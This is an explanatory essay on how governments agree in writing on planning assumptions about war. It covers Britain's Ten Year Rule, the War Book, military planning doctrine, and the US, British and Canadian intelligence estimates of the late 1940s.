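# Shared planning assumptions in government: how agencies agree in writing on the likelihood of war and other threats

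## What a shared planning assumption is and what it is for

A shared planning assumption is a statement that several government agencies agree in writing to treat as true when planning. It usually concerns something nobody in government can know, such as whether a rival state will attack, in what year, and after how much warning. Its purpose is to help agencies coordinate their plans. A defence ministry, a transport ministry and a health ministry prepare for war with separate budgets and timetables, and their combined preparations are useful only if all three plan for roughly the same war. The practice is at least a century old. Under Britain's Ten Year Rule of 1919, the armed services assumed there would be no great war for ten years, and several European governments now aim to be ready for one by 2030. Officials also use shared assumptions to plan for pandemics and, more recently, new technologies.

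Treating a statement as true for planning is different from believing it. A *forecast* is a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability. Suppose a government's analysts put the chance that a neighbouring state will attack around the end of 2030 at 10%. Ministers can accept that figure and still have every ministry plan for the attack. Say a bridge for moving troops to the border costs 1 billion, and fighting a war without it would cost 20 billion. Building it pays if the chance of war is above 1/20, or 5%. At 10%, the expected loss from having no bridge is 2 billion, twice the price. So the ministers plan for war while thinking peace nine times as likely. (The sum is crude. It leaves out peacetime traffic, and the possibility that visible preparations make the neighbour more or less inclined to attack.)

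An *intelligence estimate* is an agreed written judgement by intelligence bodies about capabilities, intentions or future events. An estimate might say that a neighbouring country will have rebuilt its tank divisions by 2029, but that its leaders have probably not decided what to do with them. Ministers may draw a planning assumption from an estimate. Analysts should revise the estimate whenever the evidence changes, but the assumption needs to stay fixed for longer, because a ministry halfway through building a bridge cannot work to a date that changes every month.

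A *scenario* is a description of a possible future that planners use to test their plans, without claiming that it will happen. For example, a neighbouring country might seize a border town in January while ice closes the main port. Planners can use a dozen scenarios at once, but they cannot work to a dozen different delivery dates.

A *contingency plan* sets out what officials will do once war looks close, and Britain's Government War Book is a good example. Mason (2026), in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, traces the series back to 1911. By 1939 every department had checklists, staffing rosters and step-by-step instructions for tasks such as evacuation and rationing. Allison (2026), in *War Books to be rewritten by the end of this year*, also lists the requisitioning of ships, censorship, the dispersal of government and the mobilisation of reserves, with a chapter for each department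 and coordination from the centre. According to the catalogue entry for the National Archives' *Cabinet Office* files, the book had three parts, covering the time before a "Precautionary Stage", the stage itself, and war. Some measures would take effect automatically during the Precautionary Stage, while others needed a separate Cabinet decision.

The instructions rest on assumptions about war, though they don't claim that one is coming. During the Cold War the main assumption was that the attacker would be the Soviet Union. Another is that some time will pass between the alarm and the attack, since a Precautionary Stage would make no sense otherwise. In 1939 there was time for Parliament to pass the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act on 24 August, ten days before Britain entered the war. Mason doubts that Britain can count on such "last days of peace" again, because an adversary would probably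 begin with disinformation, sabotage and cyber-attacks before any shooting.

### The test in military doctrine

In military planning, an assumption is a supposition about the present or the future that planners accept as true because they lack the facts. The 2017 edition of JP 5-0, the US armed forces' manual for joint planning, requires each assumption to be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue". Hammons explains this edition for planning staffs in *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) uses almost the same wording as the US manual.

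Planners can test whether an assumption is needed by removing it and checking whether anyone would have to act differently. The year of the attack is clearly needed, since without it no ministry can work out when to place an order. "The neighbour's president is a gambler" is needed only if some order or deployment depends on it. Hammons wants the list kept short for this reason, and opens with an imagined planning meeting that stalls because the staff cannot agree which assumptions they need.

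Planners also may not use an assumption to make the problem easier. Hammons's example of a bad assumption is "we will establish sea control no later than D+9", meaning nine days after the operation starts. Winning control of the sea is a task for the navy and part of the solution, so planners who assume it skip the hard part of the problem. NATO's planners also may not assume away an adversary's capabilities or credit their own side with unrealistic ones.

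A valid assumption can have little to do with prediction. Hammons notes that the US military reissues its tables of available forces every quarter, while a detailed plan generally takes 18 to 24 months to write. Six to eight editions would therefore come out during the work. Planners pick one edition and assume that the forces in it will be available, even though they know the tables will change. This lets everyone calculate from the same numbers.

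Any assumption may fail, so NATO has planners add the risks of each one to their risk list and prepare an alternative plan, which soldiers call a branch, in case it turns out false. Hammons wants them to think about this at the start, and to list the branches by asking how each assumption might fail.

### Capability and intention

Assumptions about war usually combine judgements of an adversary's capability (what it could do) and its intention (what it means to do). NATO's definition of intelligence includes both.

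Capability is easier to assess than intent, because warships and tank divisions take years to build and satellites can count them. The lack of a capability can be almost enough to rule out a threat. HistoryNet's *Assuming the Best* gives the example of an enemy with no amphibious forces, which is unlikely to invade from the sea. Having a capability is much weaker evidence that an attack is likely; British ministries, for example, do not plan for a French nuclear attack, although France has the weapons to destroy London.

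Intention is harder to know because only a few people know it, and they have good reason to hide it. They may not have decided yet, in which case there is nothing for a spy to discover. Their decision may also depend on what other governments do, including the one trying to predict it. And they can change their minds in an afternoon, far less time than the four years it takes to build a bridge.

That mismatch is the best argument for planning on capability alone, because a government that trusts a neighbour's good intentions may have no time to recover if they change. But a government that armed against everyone able to hurt it would be arming against its friends, and would soon run out of money. Somebody therefore has to write down a guess about intentions, and if nobody does it centrally, each ministry will make its own.

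### Three ministries and one date

In December 2026, an invented country's defence ministry needs artillery shells, which arrive 36 months after they are ordered. Its transport ministry would have to build a military bridge, which takes 48 months, and its health ministry needs medical stocks, which take 12 months. Each ministry has its own date for when war might come and, being short of money, starts as late as that date allows.

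| Item | Time needed | War date the ministry assumes alone | Start on that date | Start if all assume the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shells | 36 months | End of 2029 | December 2026 | December 2027 |
| Bridge | 48 months | End of 2035 | December 2031 | December 2026 |
| Medical stocks | 12 months | End of 2028 | December 2027 | December 2029 |

If war comes at the end of 2030, the shells will have been in their depots for a year and the medical stocks in their warehouses for two, and some of the drugs may be out of date. Work on the bridge will not be due to start for another year, so the shells will be on the wrong side of the river. No ministry will have made a mistake by its own standards. Yet the country will not have all three until the end of 2035, because a plan that needs every item is ready only when the last one is, however early the other ministries spent their money.

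If all three ministries instead assume the end of 2030, the transport ministry must start building this month, because any delay would make the bridge late. The defence ministry has a year to get the money into the 2027 budget and agree a contract, which it must sign by December 2027. The health ministry should reserve the money for 2029 and wait, since drugs bought now would age in storage.

The common date also shows what cannot be done in time. If the three had agreed on the end of 2029, the transport ministry would have had to report immediately that no bridge could be ready by then, and the government could have considered ferries instead.

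Warning time, the interval a government expects between the first signs of a threat and the attack, also matters. If ministries can rely on 12 months of warning, the health ministry may be able to wait for those signs and still prepare in time. Twelve months is too short for the shells and the bridge. If an item takes longer to obtain than the warning lasts, a ministry has to order it based on an assumption, before there is evidence that war is coming.

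A government can reduce this dependence by buying things that are useful in many emergencies. The British minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Emergencies*, was asked in April 2026 about progress on the War Book and replied that existing contingency plans relied on generic capabilities, with specialised ones added where the risk warranted them. This approach is sensible for generators and field hospitals but helps less with artillery shells or a bridge over a particular river.

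### What the document settles, and who writes it

A document of this kind can settle who the adversary is, how likely war is, when it might come, and with how much warning. In the invented country, the adversary's identity determines which river the bridge must cross. The likelihood of war affects how much is worth spending, the date affects when to order, and the warning time affects what can wait. Few governments settle all four in one paper, and papers often give a date without a probability.

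Warning time needs more than a single number. Hammons has planners fill in one blank for weeks or months of ambiguous warning and another for hours, days or weeks of unambiguous warning. Troops massing at a border are an ambiguous sign, because they might be there for an exercise or a bluff. If ministers will not spend money or call up reserves on ambiguous signs, they can use only the shorter, unambiguous warning.

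Officials close to the subject usually draft the assumptions, and a central body reconciles the drafts. In the US commands that Hammons describes, intelligence officers supply much of the material on the threat, a planning group writes the assumptions, and the important ones go up to the commander and the Secretary of Defense. In Britain's national risk assessment, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), one lead department is responsible for each risk and judges its likelihood and impact over the next two to five years. Expert panels with independent chairs then review the work. The resulting assessment includes a *reasonable worst case*, the most severe version of the risk that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for.

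Ministers normally approve assumptions about war, often in cabinet or one of its committees. Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack, but how much risk the country should carry, and at what cost, is a political decision. Ministries also have a stake in when war is assumed to be possible. An armed service that wants new ships will find an early date persuasive, while a finance ministry will prefer a late one. The transport ministry has little cause to accept the defence ministry's date if that means paying for a bridge, so someone with authority over both has to impose it.

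### Two dangers

A shared assumption can be wrong, and sharing it makes the error worse in one respect. If war came at the end of 2028, the three ministries would have been better off with separate dates, because the health ministry would at least have had its stocks. Under the common date of 2030, the bridge would be half built, the shells would be two years from delivery, and nobody would have ordered any medicines. Separate dates provide a little insurance against error, which ministries give up when they agree on one date. Marshall warns in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* that failing to understand or manage assumptions can end in "catastrophic failure".

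The War Book rested from the beginning on the assumption that people who had never seen it could pick it up and operate it. Mason recounts that Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who sat on the War Book sub-committee from 1935, later called this assumption fallacious. Ministers also turned out to need a deep knowledge of how the measures depended on one another.

The other danger is that nobody re-examines the assumption. Once contracts and budgets depend on a date, reconsidering it makes work for every ministry, and the officials who remember why it was chosen move to other jobs. Renewing the assumption out of habit is no better. Suppose the three ministries had agreed in December 2026 on the end of 2031, and each December they postponed the date by a year without reviewing the reasons for it. The transport ministry would never start the bridge because it would always have a year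 to spare.

Governments can also neglect a plan by letting it lapse. Allison writes that the War Book practice declined after 1991, when the prospect of general war stopped shaping British planning, and Defence Online (2026) gives 2004 as the year of the last update. In April 2026, four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the chief of the defence staff confirmed that the government was writing a new War Book, and ministers have since promised it by the end of the year. Mason points out that the gap has made the job much harder than it was in 1939, when officials had an unbroken series of War Books to work from and colleagues who remembered living under emergency powers in the previous war.

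## Britain's Ten Year Rule and its replacement, 1919 to 1939

On 15 August 1919, nine months after the armistice, Britain's War Cabinet adopted what later became known as the Ten Year Rule. The army, navy and air force were to revise their Estimates, the yearly requests for money that ministers put to Parliament, on the assumption that the Empire would "not be engaged in any great war during the next ten years" and would need no expeditionary force to fight one (Megargee 2000, *The Army Before Last*). An expeditionary force meant an army ready to ship to the Continent, like the one Britain sent to France in 1914. The army and air force would instead garrison India, Egypt and other British-controlled territory, and support the civil authorities at home.

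Ministers wanted to save money. Interest on government debt cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s, up from about £20 million in 1913 (Duncan Weldon, *The fourth arm of defence*, Engelsberg Ideas). The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told the Commons that armaments were the only place to look for large savings. Three days after the decision, he also reminded MPs of the Duke of Wellington's advice at the end of the Napoleonic Wars. By his account, the duke saw only financial, social and industrial dangers, and Britain then fought no big European war for forty years (Hansard, 1919).

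A spending ceiling went with the assumption. Crafts (2012), in *UK Defence News, 1920-1938*, gives it as £135 million for a "normal year", made up of £60 million for the navy and £75 million for the army and air force together. (Megargee puts the total at £120 million, with the same £75 million for the army and air force.)

Ministers chose the figure of ten years without an intelligence estimate. According to Megargee, they made no detailed study of how foreign relations might develop, the Foreign Secretary was absent, and the Cabinet ignored an Admiralty paper that recommended five years. Field Marshal Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the army, agreed that a European war was some way off, but he thought Britain was now more likely to need troops somewhere in the Empire. He also argued that ministers should have worked out what forces their commitments required before settling the budget.

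The assumption in 1919 that there would be no great war for ten years was a reasonable guess. Germany had lost the war, Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire had collapsed, and Russia was in civil war. The guess also proved correct, since no great war had begun by August 1929. Ten years has remained a common planning period, for example in Australian defence.

### Ten years that never got shorter

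The Ten Year Rule was meant to hold down military spending, but in 1923 the navy and the air force used it to argue for more. Crafts draws here on Ferris's *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924* (1987). The services said that because the rule assumed peace only until 1929, they should be fully ready for a major war by then. The government approved an expansion to 52 air squadrons and a programme of 30 cruisers, which Ferris regards as the greatest British rearmament programme between the wars before 1936.

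The rule's status was also unclear. The Cabinet had meant it to last one year, but its assumptions stayed in place after that, and the Cabinet did not formally review it until 1924. In February 1924 an MP asked Ramsay MacDonald, the new Labour prime minister, whether his government endorsed the rule. MacDonald replied that ministers had not had occasion to revise it (Hansard, 1924). The Cabinet renewed the rule every year from 1924, and in 1925 it accepted the Treasury's interpretation of the rule rather than the armed services'.

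The rule became permanent in 1928, at the urging of Winston Churchill, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer. On 5 July the Committee of Imperial Defence, in which ministers, service chiefs and officials discussed defence policy, recommended that the service Estimates rest on the assumption that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928), the Cabinet minutes that quote this assumption, also lists safeguards. The committee would review the assumption every year, no later than June, and its secretary had to remind the prime minister when the review was due. Any department that thought circumstances had changed had to ask for a review at once, and the governments of the Dominions, such as Canada and Australia, had the right to do so.

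The words "at any given date" made the ten years start again each morning.

| Date on which a planner asks | Safe until, on the 1919 wording | Safe until, on the 1928 wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 1928 | 15 August 1929 | 5 July 1938 |
| 5 July 1930 | Already expired | 5 July 1940 |
| 22 March 1932 | Already expired | 22 March 1942 |

A warship that took four years to build had to be started by August 1925 if the navy was to have it by the end of the 1919 period. Under the 1928 wording, a planner in July 1928 could delay the start until July 1934, and a planner in July 1930 could delay it until July 1936, so the start was always six years away. In general, work on an item that takes *L* years to obtain is always due to begin in 10 − *L* years, so it never falls due for anything with a lead time under ten years.

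The annual renewals since 1924 had worked in much the same way, but each required a decision. After July 1928 the assumption continued unless ministers decided to end it.

Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, argued in the Committee of Imperial Defence that nobody could say at any given moment that war was impossible for the next ten years, and that it would be most dangerous to suggest Britain could be nine and a half years away from preparedness. A defender of the rule could answer the first objection by saying that the rule was a budgeting assumption and nobody had to believe it. The second is harder to answer, because services that plan on ten years but get five years' warning will be five years late even if nobody believed the assumption.

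Churchill had a better defence of the rule. According to *Interwar*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press history of the British and Commonwealth armies, he meant it to hold back mass production and leave the services free to develop new weapons, which makes sense when weapons go out of date quickly. But he also seems to have expected a long peace. Maurer (2012) quotes a letter in which he told the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, that he did not see "the slightest chance" of a war with Japan in their lifetime. He expected Japan to attack only if another great power already had Britain in trouble, which is roughly what happened in 1941.

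Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939, so the rule's assumption of "no major war for ten years" was true until the beginning of September 1929. The rule lasted about twelve and a half years, and the assumption was false for the last two and a half.

The yearly review was meant to show when the assumption no longer held. In the German election of 1930, extremist parties had taken nearly a third of the votes. In the spring of 1931 Sir George Milne, the head of the army, warned the committee that Italy and the defeated states of 1918 were forming a bloc to revise the peace settlement. In April Sir Frederick Field, the head of the navy, reported that the fleet could not protect Britain's trade in a war. MacDonald, again prime minister, wanted to abolish the rule, but his Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, fought to keep it. The committee held its review in June and reaffirmed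 the assumption despite the warnings, according to the chapter *Disarmament and Rearmament* in Basil Collier's official history.

### Cancellation without money

A few months later Japan began military operations in Manchuria, and early in 1932 it attacked Shanghai, where Britain had large commercial interests. Collier writes that Britain could not act firmly to protect them without risking a war it was in no condition to fight. Within a month the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three services, warned of "the writing on the wall". They asked the government to cancel the rule and start paying for purely defensive commitments without waiting for the disarmament conference then meeting in Geneva.

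The Committee of Imperial Defence agreed on 22 March 1932 and the Cabinet the following day. Britain was in the middle of the slump, and the Cabinet added a caveat, quoted by Weldon, that the decision "must not be taken to justify an expanding expenditure" on defence that ignored the grave state of the country's finances and economy. Ministers did approve completing the naval base at Singapore by 1936, along with some naval and air measures to protect it in the meantime. The main effect on Britain's own defences was the loss of an air squadron, which went to Singapore.

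The services were therefore free to plan for a war but had no money to prepare for one. They also had no agreed enemy or date, and the Cabinet took nearly twenty months to appoint a body that could propose either. During that time Hitler came to power and Germany left the League of Nations. The Chiefs of Staff reminded ministers that cancelling the rule had not fixed the deficiencies it had caused.

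### The Defence Requirements Committee

The new body was the Defence Requirements Committee, which first met on 14 November 1933. The National Archives' *Extract from a review dated 1935 covering defence policy, 1923-1935* (1935) gives its task as preparing a programme for "meeting our worst deficiencies". Sir Maurice Hankey, the Cabinet Secretary, chaired the committee, and the other members included the three Chiefs of Staff, the Secretary to the Treasury and the permanent head of the Foreign Office. The officials who knew about foreign governments, forces and money now had to agree on one paper, whereas ministers had fixed the assumption in 1919 without the Foreign Secretary present.

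The Defence Requirements Committee started from a recent finding by the Committee of Imperial Defence that the chief danger for the moment was in the Far East, but it soon decided that the "ultimate potential enemy" was Germany, a judgement about the future. The 1935 review puts Germany's known strength in February 1934 at 234 aircraft of military types, with another 65 under construction, and Collier notes that there was no evidence of a German plan to attack Britain. But Germany plainly meant to rearm and to pursue its aims whatever its neighbours thought. Britain had also guaranteed the French and Belgian borders with Germany under the Locarno treaties of 1925, so a war over either border could draw it in.

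The army's General Staff believed that Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939. The committee's first report, in February 1934, proposed about £71 million of capital spending over five years, roughly half of it for the army. The committee wanted a field force of four infantry divisions, a cavalry division and a tank brigade, with supporting units, able to leave for the Continent within a month of the outbreak of war. It also wanted the air force to complete the 52 squadrons approved in 1923.

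*Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of M. M. Postan's official history of British war production, points out that when the Cabinet agreed to correct the deficiencies over five years, it implicitly halved the time in which it expected no war. The new period also had a fixed end. Ministers adopted an air programme in July 1934 that was due for completion by the end of 1938 or early in 1939, and each year of delay left one year less before that date.

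Ministers cut the committee's proposed capital spending by about a third and the army's share by about half. They also chose a larger air force than the committee had asked for, mainly as a deterrent. Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor, agreed that Britain needed an expeditionary force to keep Germany out of the Low Countries. According to *Interwar*, he did not believe that Germany would be ready within five years, the rough date the officials had agreed on, and he wanted to spread the army's programme over a longer period.

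The second report, in July 1935, was blunter. Megargee summarises it as a warning that Britain could not assume its position would be secure after January 1939. But the services could hardly be ready before 1942, even with an immediate loan of £200 million, because British industry lacked the capacity to rearm quickly. War came in September 1939, eight months after the first date. By giving both dates, the committee showed ministers how late they already were, which the Ten Year Rule could never do. The Cabinet approved a full rearmament programme only in February 1936, after a third report, which Gibbs, in *Grand Strategy*, dates to November 1935.

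### How much of the damage did the rule do?

Critics say the rule left Britain unready for war in 1939. The table gives defence spending in millions of pounds for each financial year (April to March). The first figure comes from a different count, and the second is the 1920/21 budget plus two later increases.

| Year | £m | Year | £m | Year | £m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919/20 | 766 | 1926/27 | 116.7 | 1933/34 | 107.9 |
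| 1920/21 | 290.2 | 1927/28 | 117.4 | 1934/35 | 113.9 |
| 1921/22 | 189.5 | 1928/29 | 113.5 | 1935/36 | 136.9 |
| 1922/23 | 111.0 | 1929/30 | 113.0 | 1936/37 | 186.1 |
| 1923/24 | 105.8 | 1930/31 | 110.5 | 1937/38 | 262.1 |
| 1924/25 | 114.7 | 1931/32 | 107.3 | 1938/39 | 382.5 |
| 1925/26 | 119.4 | 1932/33 | 103.0 | 1939/40 | 719.0 |

Postan's opening chapter, *Introductory*, gives the traditional account, in which governments acted on the ten-year assumption and let the forces and their equipment run down. He reports that over the ten years to March 1933 the three services spent an average of £23 million a year on buying and maintaining armaments, about a fifth of all defence spending, of which the army's share was about £2 million. In 1936 the army owned 375 tanks, of which 304 were officially obsolete. Britain had at least four great armament firms in 1913 but only one, Vickers-Armstrong,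 in 1934. The Westland aircraft company at one time made stainless steel beer barrels to stay in business.

This evidence shows that Britain was badly armed by the early 1930s, but not that the rule was the cause. Ferris's 1987 article weakened the traditional account by examining the timing. If the rule had governed budgets from 1919, spending should have dropped quickly to the £135 million ceiling, but in 1920/21 it was more than twice that. In 1921 the services had ambitions that might have cost £190 million a year, and they seemed to be winning the argument. Ferris concluded that the rule had little effect on the services' policies before about 1924.

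The deep cut came in 1922, after a committee of businessmen under Sir Eric Geddes had looked for savings across government. Voters were angry about taxes and waste, and candidates were winning votes by promising to spend less. The committee used the rule to argue that the army no longer had to keep six divisions for general service, because there would be no major war in the near future. The rule therefore helped justify cuts that ministers had strong reasons to make anyway. Even so, spending on the services never fell to the ceiling in real terms. Prices had dropped so far that the £111 million spent in 1922/23 bought slightly more than £135 million would have bought in 1919.

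Historians disagree less about the years from 1925 to 1932, when the Treasury used the rule to tighten its control. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, accepts this, but finds that even in the 1920s the rule's effect was more modest than historians had generally thought. He also denies that Churchill instigated the rule in 1919 or can be blamed for its effects after he left the Treasury in 1929. Ferris (1989), in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, adds that Churchill reduced the Estimates far less than the Chancellors before and after him. Churchill cut some of the programmes the services proposed but left their existing strength alone. This fits the table, which shows spending of £114.7 million in the year he arrived and £113.5 million in his last full year.

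On Crafts's reading of Ferris, the expansion approved in 1923 and later cancelled would have added about £35 million a year from 1926/27. If the Ten Year Rule alone had blocked all of it until 1932, the services would have lost £210 million over six years, which is a rough upper limit. Crafts allows for only about half of the increase when estimating what people could reasonably have expected in 1923. That brings the loss to £105 million, which is less than the rise in spending between 1937/38 and 1938/39.

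Much of what the money bought would have been out of date by 1939. An aircraft ordered in 1927 would have been little use against the German air force. Factories and skilled workers would have kept more of their value, and the rule probably did most harm by holding back this industrial capacity. By early 1938, Postan writes, aircraft orders had reached the limit of what the industry could produce. But a London School of Economics thesis, *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, gives another cause for the arms industry's neglect. Officials had seen ordinary firms mass-produce weapons during the First World War and concluded that specialist arms makers were less important. The thesis treats this belief as a more important cause than disarmament or budget cuts.

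The slump's effect on defence spending is easier to separate from the rule's, though the figures need adjusting for falling prices. Between 1928/29 and 1932/33 spending fell by about £10 million, but prices fell faster. At 1938 prices, the amount budgeted for defence rose from £108.1 million to £115.0 million. Crafts uses retail prices for this adjustment, which may be a poor guide to the cost of warships. Spending on armaments did fall, above all in the navy, where it dropped from £14.4 million to £10.7 million in the year to March 1931. The government was short of money and had just signed the London Naval Treaty, which limited Britain to 50 cruisers when the Admiralty wanted 70. Field had blamed both "the operation of the 'ten-year-decision' and the clamant need for economy".

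The cancellation of the rule in March 1932 is the closest thing to an experiment on its effect. If the rule had been the main restraint on spending, spending should have jumped once the services had time to place orders. Instead it rose by about 5% in 1933/34 and 6% in 1934/35, close to the increase of roughly 10% by 1935 that Chamberlain had expected. Megargee calls the rule "a symptom, not the disease", and these two years are good evidence for his view.

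The pressures that had produced the rule remained. Ministers hoped until 1934 that the Geneva conference would limit armaments, and much of the public hoped so for longer. Gibbs, who wrote the official history of rearmament policy, thought Baldwin and Chamberlain "swam with a very strong tide". The Treasury considered a sound economy a "fourth arm of defence", because Britain expected to win a long war by outlasting Germany. As late as autumn 1937, the minister for coordinating defence reminded the Chiefs of Staff that rearmament must not interfere with normal trade.

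Britain's armed services were not equally unready for war. In September 1939 the air force had 39 fighter squadrons, 26 of them with Spitfires, Hurricanes or other modern aircraft. A year earlier, only six of its 26 fighter squadrons had been modern. The army was much worse off, largely because of decisions ministers took after the rule had ended. They halved its share in 1934. In December 1937 they accepted a review by Sir Thomas Inskip, the coordinating minister, which put the air defence of Britain and the protection of its trade routes first, the defence of the Empire next and help for European allies last. According to Peden's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, the War Office was then required to fit its plans to a smaller budget and cut anti-aircraft units by more than the expeditionary force, contrary to the priorities the Cabinet had just approved.

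In February 1939 Chamberlain, by then prime minister, reluctantly agreed to equip the regular army for a war on the Continent, which left the War Office about six months before war began. Peden thinks that ministers would probably have taken greater risks with the economy in 1938 if they had known that war would begin in September 1939. They were planning for long-term deterrence, which they believed depended more on a stable economy than on an additional army division.

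## Agreeing on the danger of war with the Soviet Union, 1946 to 1955

After 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada expected to fight the next great war together, against the Soviet Union, and they tried to agree on when it might come and what it would look like. This was harder than in 1934, when the British officials who settled on Germany as the ultimate enemy only had to persuade their own ministers. The historian Timothy Sayle follows these attempts through the Canadian archives in *The Next War* (2025). Canada had the least influence over the results, and its officials wrote many memoranda about what they disliked in them.

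The Canadians started with a period of ten years, as the British had in 1919. In July 1944 the Canadian Chiefs of Staff asked American officers whether they agreed that North America would face no danger of attack in the decade after the war. Some of the Americans saw no reason for a war with the Soviet Union, but others would not accept the assumption because Congress might hear of it and cut the services' budgets. In Ottawa the head of the air force, Robert Leckie, saw a "grave danger" in assuming that there was no threat. Sayle (2025), in *A Third World War in the Making?*, points out that officers like Leckie objected to planning as if war were unlikely, though they did not necessarily disagree with the diplomats who thought it was. Both views were hard for a committee to fit into one sentence, and much of the drafting over the next decade was an attempt to do so.

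In May 1946 American and Canadian officers met in Washington to write an estimate of the threat to North America (an "appreciation", in Canadian and British usage) and a defence plan to go with it. The estimate was essentially an American paper. It described how a power that had conquered Europe would go on to attack North America by way of Greenland, Labrador and Alaska. The Americans, as was their custom, did not name that power, and they refused to discuss whether it intended to attack anyone. Canadian intelligence officers had to tell their prime minister orally that the enemy was the Soviet Union. In September, while the Americans were pressing the Canadians on air defence and bases, the US Army's member of the two countries' joint defence board quoted the estimate to them as something everyone had agreed to.

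Ministers in Ottawa now saw that an agreed estimate might commit them to spending. Brooke Claxton, soon to be defence minister, warned that the Americans expected North America to be the main target, whereas Canadian staffs expected only a diversionary attack. Building defences against the attack the Americans expected, he wrote, would give Canada "a Maginot line" across its north. In November 1946 the Cabinet decided that it would not approve any joint defence plan without a truly agreed estimate that diplomats as well as officers had discussed.

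### Drafting ACAI 5

In May 1947 the American and Canadian teams decided that the 1946 text needed no substantial changes, but Ottawa would not accept that. In August 1948 the military planners tried again and ordered a single estimate from both countries' intelligence committees. They asked for the date by which Soviet leaders might think themselves strong enough to attack. They also wanted the years ahead divided into periods, with a new period starting whenever Soviet capability or strategy would change significantly. The result was ACAI 5, the first paper in the American-Canadian Agreed Intelligence series.

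Sayle (2025), in *Agreed Intelligence*, follows the drafting almost day by day. The teams met in Washington on 27 September. The Americans presented a complete draft and expected to agree on it within a few days, but the teams spent much of the conference discussing the title, the question and the assumptions. The Canadians thought this time well spent, because the Americans stopped treating them as commentators on an American paper.

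On 13 October the teams met again in Ottawa, this time with a draft from each side. They split the text by subject, edited the parts and put them back together. They took the sections on ground, air and naval forces and on new weapons from the American draft, and those on the basic concept, Soviet capabilities and probable courses of action from the Canadian one. They agreed on the conclusions on 21 October, and five days later the paper, which the Canadians thought rather bulky, went to Washington by air.

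The Canadian team reported "no differences of opinion worthy of mention", and its calculations closely matched the American ones. This agreement is weaker evidence for the estimate than it looks, because the two countries already exchanged intelligence and the Americans had far more to give. Analysts who work from the same figures will often get the same answer, even if the figures are wrong.

No disagreement appeared until the Canadian Joint Intelligence Committee, which had sent the team, read the finished paper in November. The paper divided the future into two periods, 1949 to 1952 and 1953 to 1956, because the Americans expected the first Soviet atomic test in 1953. The committee saw no particular importance in that year, perhaps because a single test would not give the Soviets an arsenal, and would have preferred to concentrate on 1956. Its members feared that military planners would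 treat 1953 as a critical date, although the division had nothing to do with the likelihood of war.

This fear was reasonable, because the planners had asked when Soviet leaders might feel ready to attack, and readers looking for a date will probably find one in a heading that begins with 1953.

The committee's chairman, a diplomat called Bill Crean, wrote to his American counterpart, and the teams spent another week in Washington in December. The Americans wanted separate estimates for an immediate emergency and for the long range, while the Canadians wanted a single estimate that treated the future as one period. They agreed on one paper, ACAI 5/1, with sub-headings for 1949 and 1956 under each subject. A planner could still mistake 1956 for a war date, but the paper no longer had a boundary in the middle to suggest an earlier one. The teams also replaced some Soviet naval figures that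 the Americans had taken from the wrong year.

### Bombers and the "maximum capability" convention

The bomber numbers caused more trouble. In February 1949 the Americans sent amendments that credited the Soviet Union with a much larger long-range air force. One of their figures was two and a half times the British estimate that the Canadian air force had seen. The Canadian director of air intelligence, Wing Commander William Weiser, suspected that the US Air Force's desire to expand had influenced the intelligence. The Americans replied that British air force officers had just accepted the higher numbers at a conference with them. Canada had been using British estimates to check American ones, so the agreement between its two allies also deprived it of an independent check.

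The Americans then offered to print the two countries' figures side by side. The Canadians refused, because a joint plan could not be based on two different numbers. Printing both sets would have shown readers that the experts disagreed, perhaps by a factor of two or more. But anyone deciding how many fighter squadrons to station in Alberta would have had to choose one set, and the Americans and Canadians might have chosen differently.

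The numbers rested on a convention known as "maximum capability". ACAI 5/2, the next revision, assumed that the Soviet Union would use every weapon able to reach North America against that continent and keep none for Europe or the Middle East. Nobody believed this, and the Canadians had concluded in a study of May 1948 that the Soviet Union would use its strength to seize the places from which its enemies could bomb it, including West Germany, France, Greece, Turkey and the Arab states.

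An upper limit is useful because a defender cannot know in advance where the bombers will go. But planners can overstate the total threat when they add several upper limits together. Suppose the Soviet Union has 100 long-range bombers, and one team estimates the threat to North America while another estimates the threat to Britain. If each team counts all 100, each has the correct maximum for its own region, but allies who build both sets of defences will have prepared for 200 bombers.

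The Canadian committee accepted the convention and explained it to the Chiefs of Staff in a covering memorandum. The committee wrote that anything better would have required a worldwide survey of Soviet strategy, which the teams were not equipped to make. The Chiefs approved ACAI 5/2 in August 1949. They had read the explanation, but other readers may not have, because a covering memorandum is easily separated from its paper.

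### ABCI 15 and the bomb

While Canada argued with the United States about North America, American and British teams had agreed on an estimate for the whole world, ABAI 5 (American-British Agreed Intelligence), without Canada. Crean asked for Canada to join in the revision, and the three countries opened a conference in Washington on 12 September 1949. The American chairman, Major General W. E. Todd, soon announced that the conference, the first of its kind, would also be the last. The Canadians gradually worked out that the Americans and British wanted to move such work into the new North Atlantic alliance.

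At the opening meeting Rear Admiral Thomas Inglis, the director of US naval intelligence, called the paper they were about to write the principal one on which all planning would rest. He also said planners thought ABAI 5 had overrated the Soviet Union, which could not really overrun all of Europe and the Middle East in six months. Brigadier Valentine Boucher, who led the British team, admitted that his side had also been pressed about possible exaggeration, but said the British authorities still wanted to show planners the maximum and be cautious about reducing it.

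The result, ABCI 15, had two parts, one for a war in 1950 and one for a war in 1956 or 1957. The first part ran to more than 80 pages, and its first page recorded a disagreement about warning time. The British and Canadians thought war unlikely, and expected a build-up of three to four months before any attack in 1950. The Americans thought the Soviet Union could attack without mobilising, and so without warning. Including both views was honest but gave planners little help, because they still had to choose between them.

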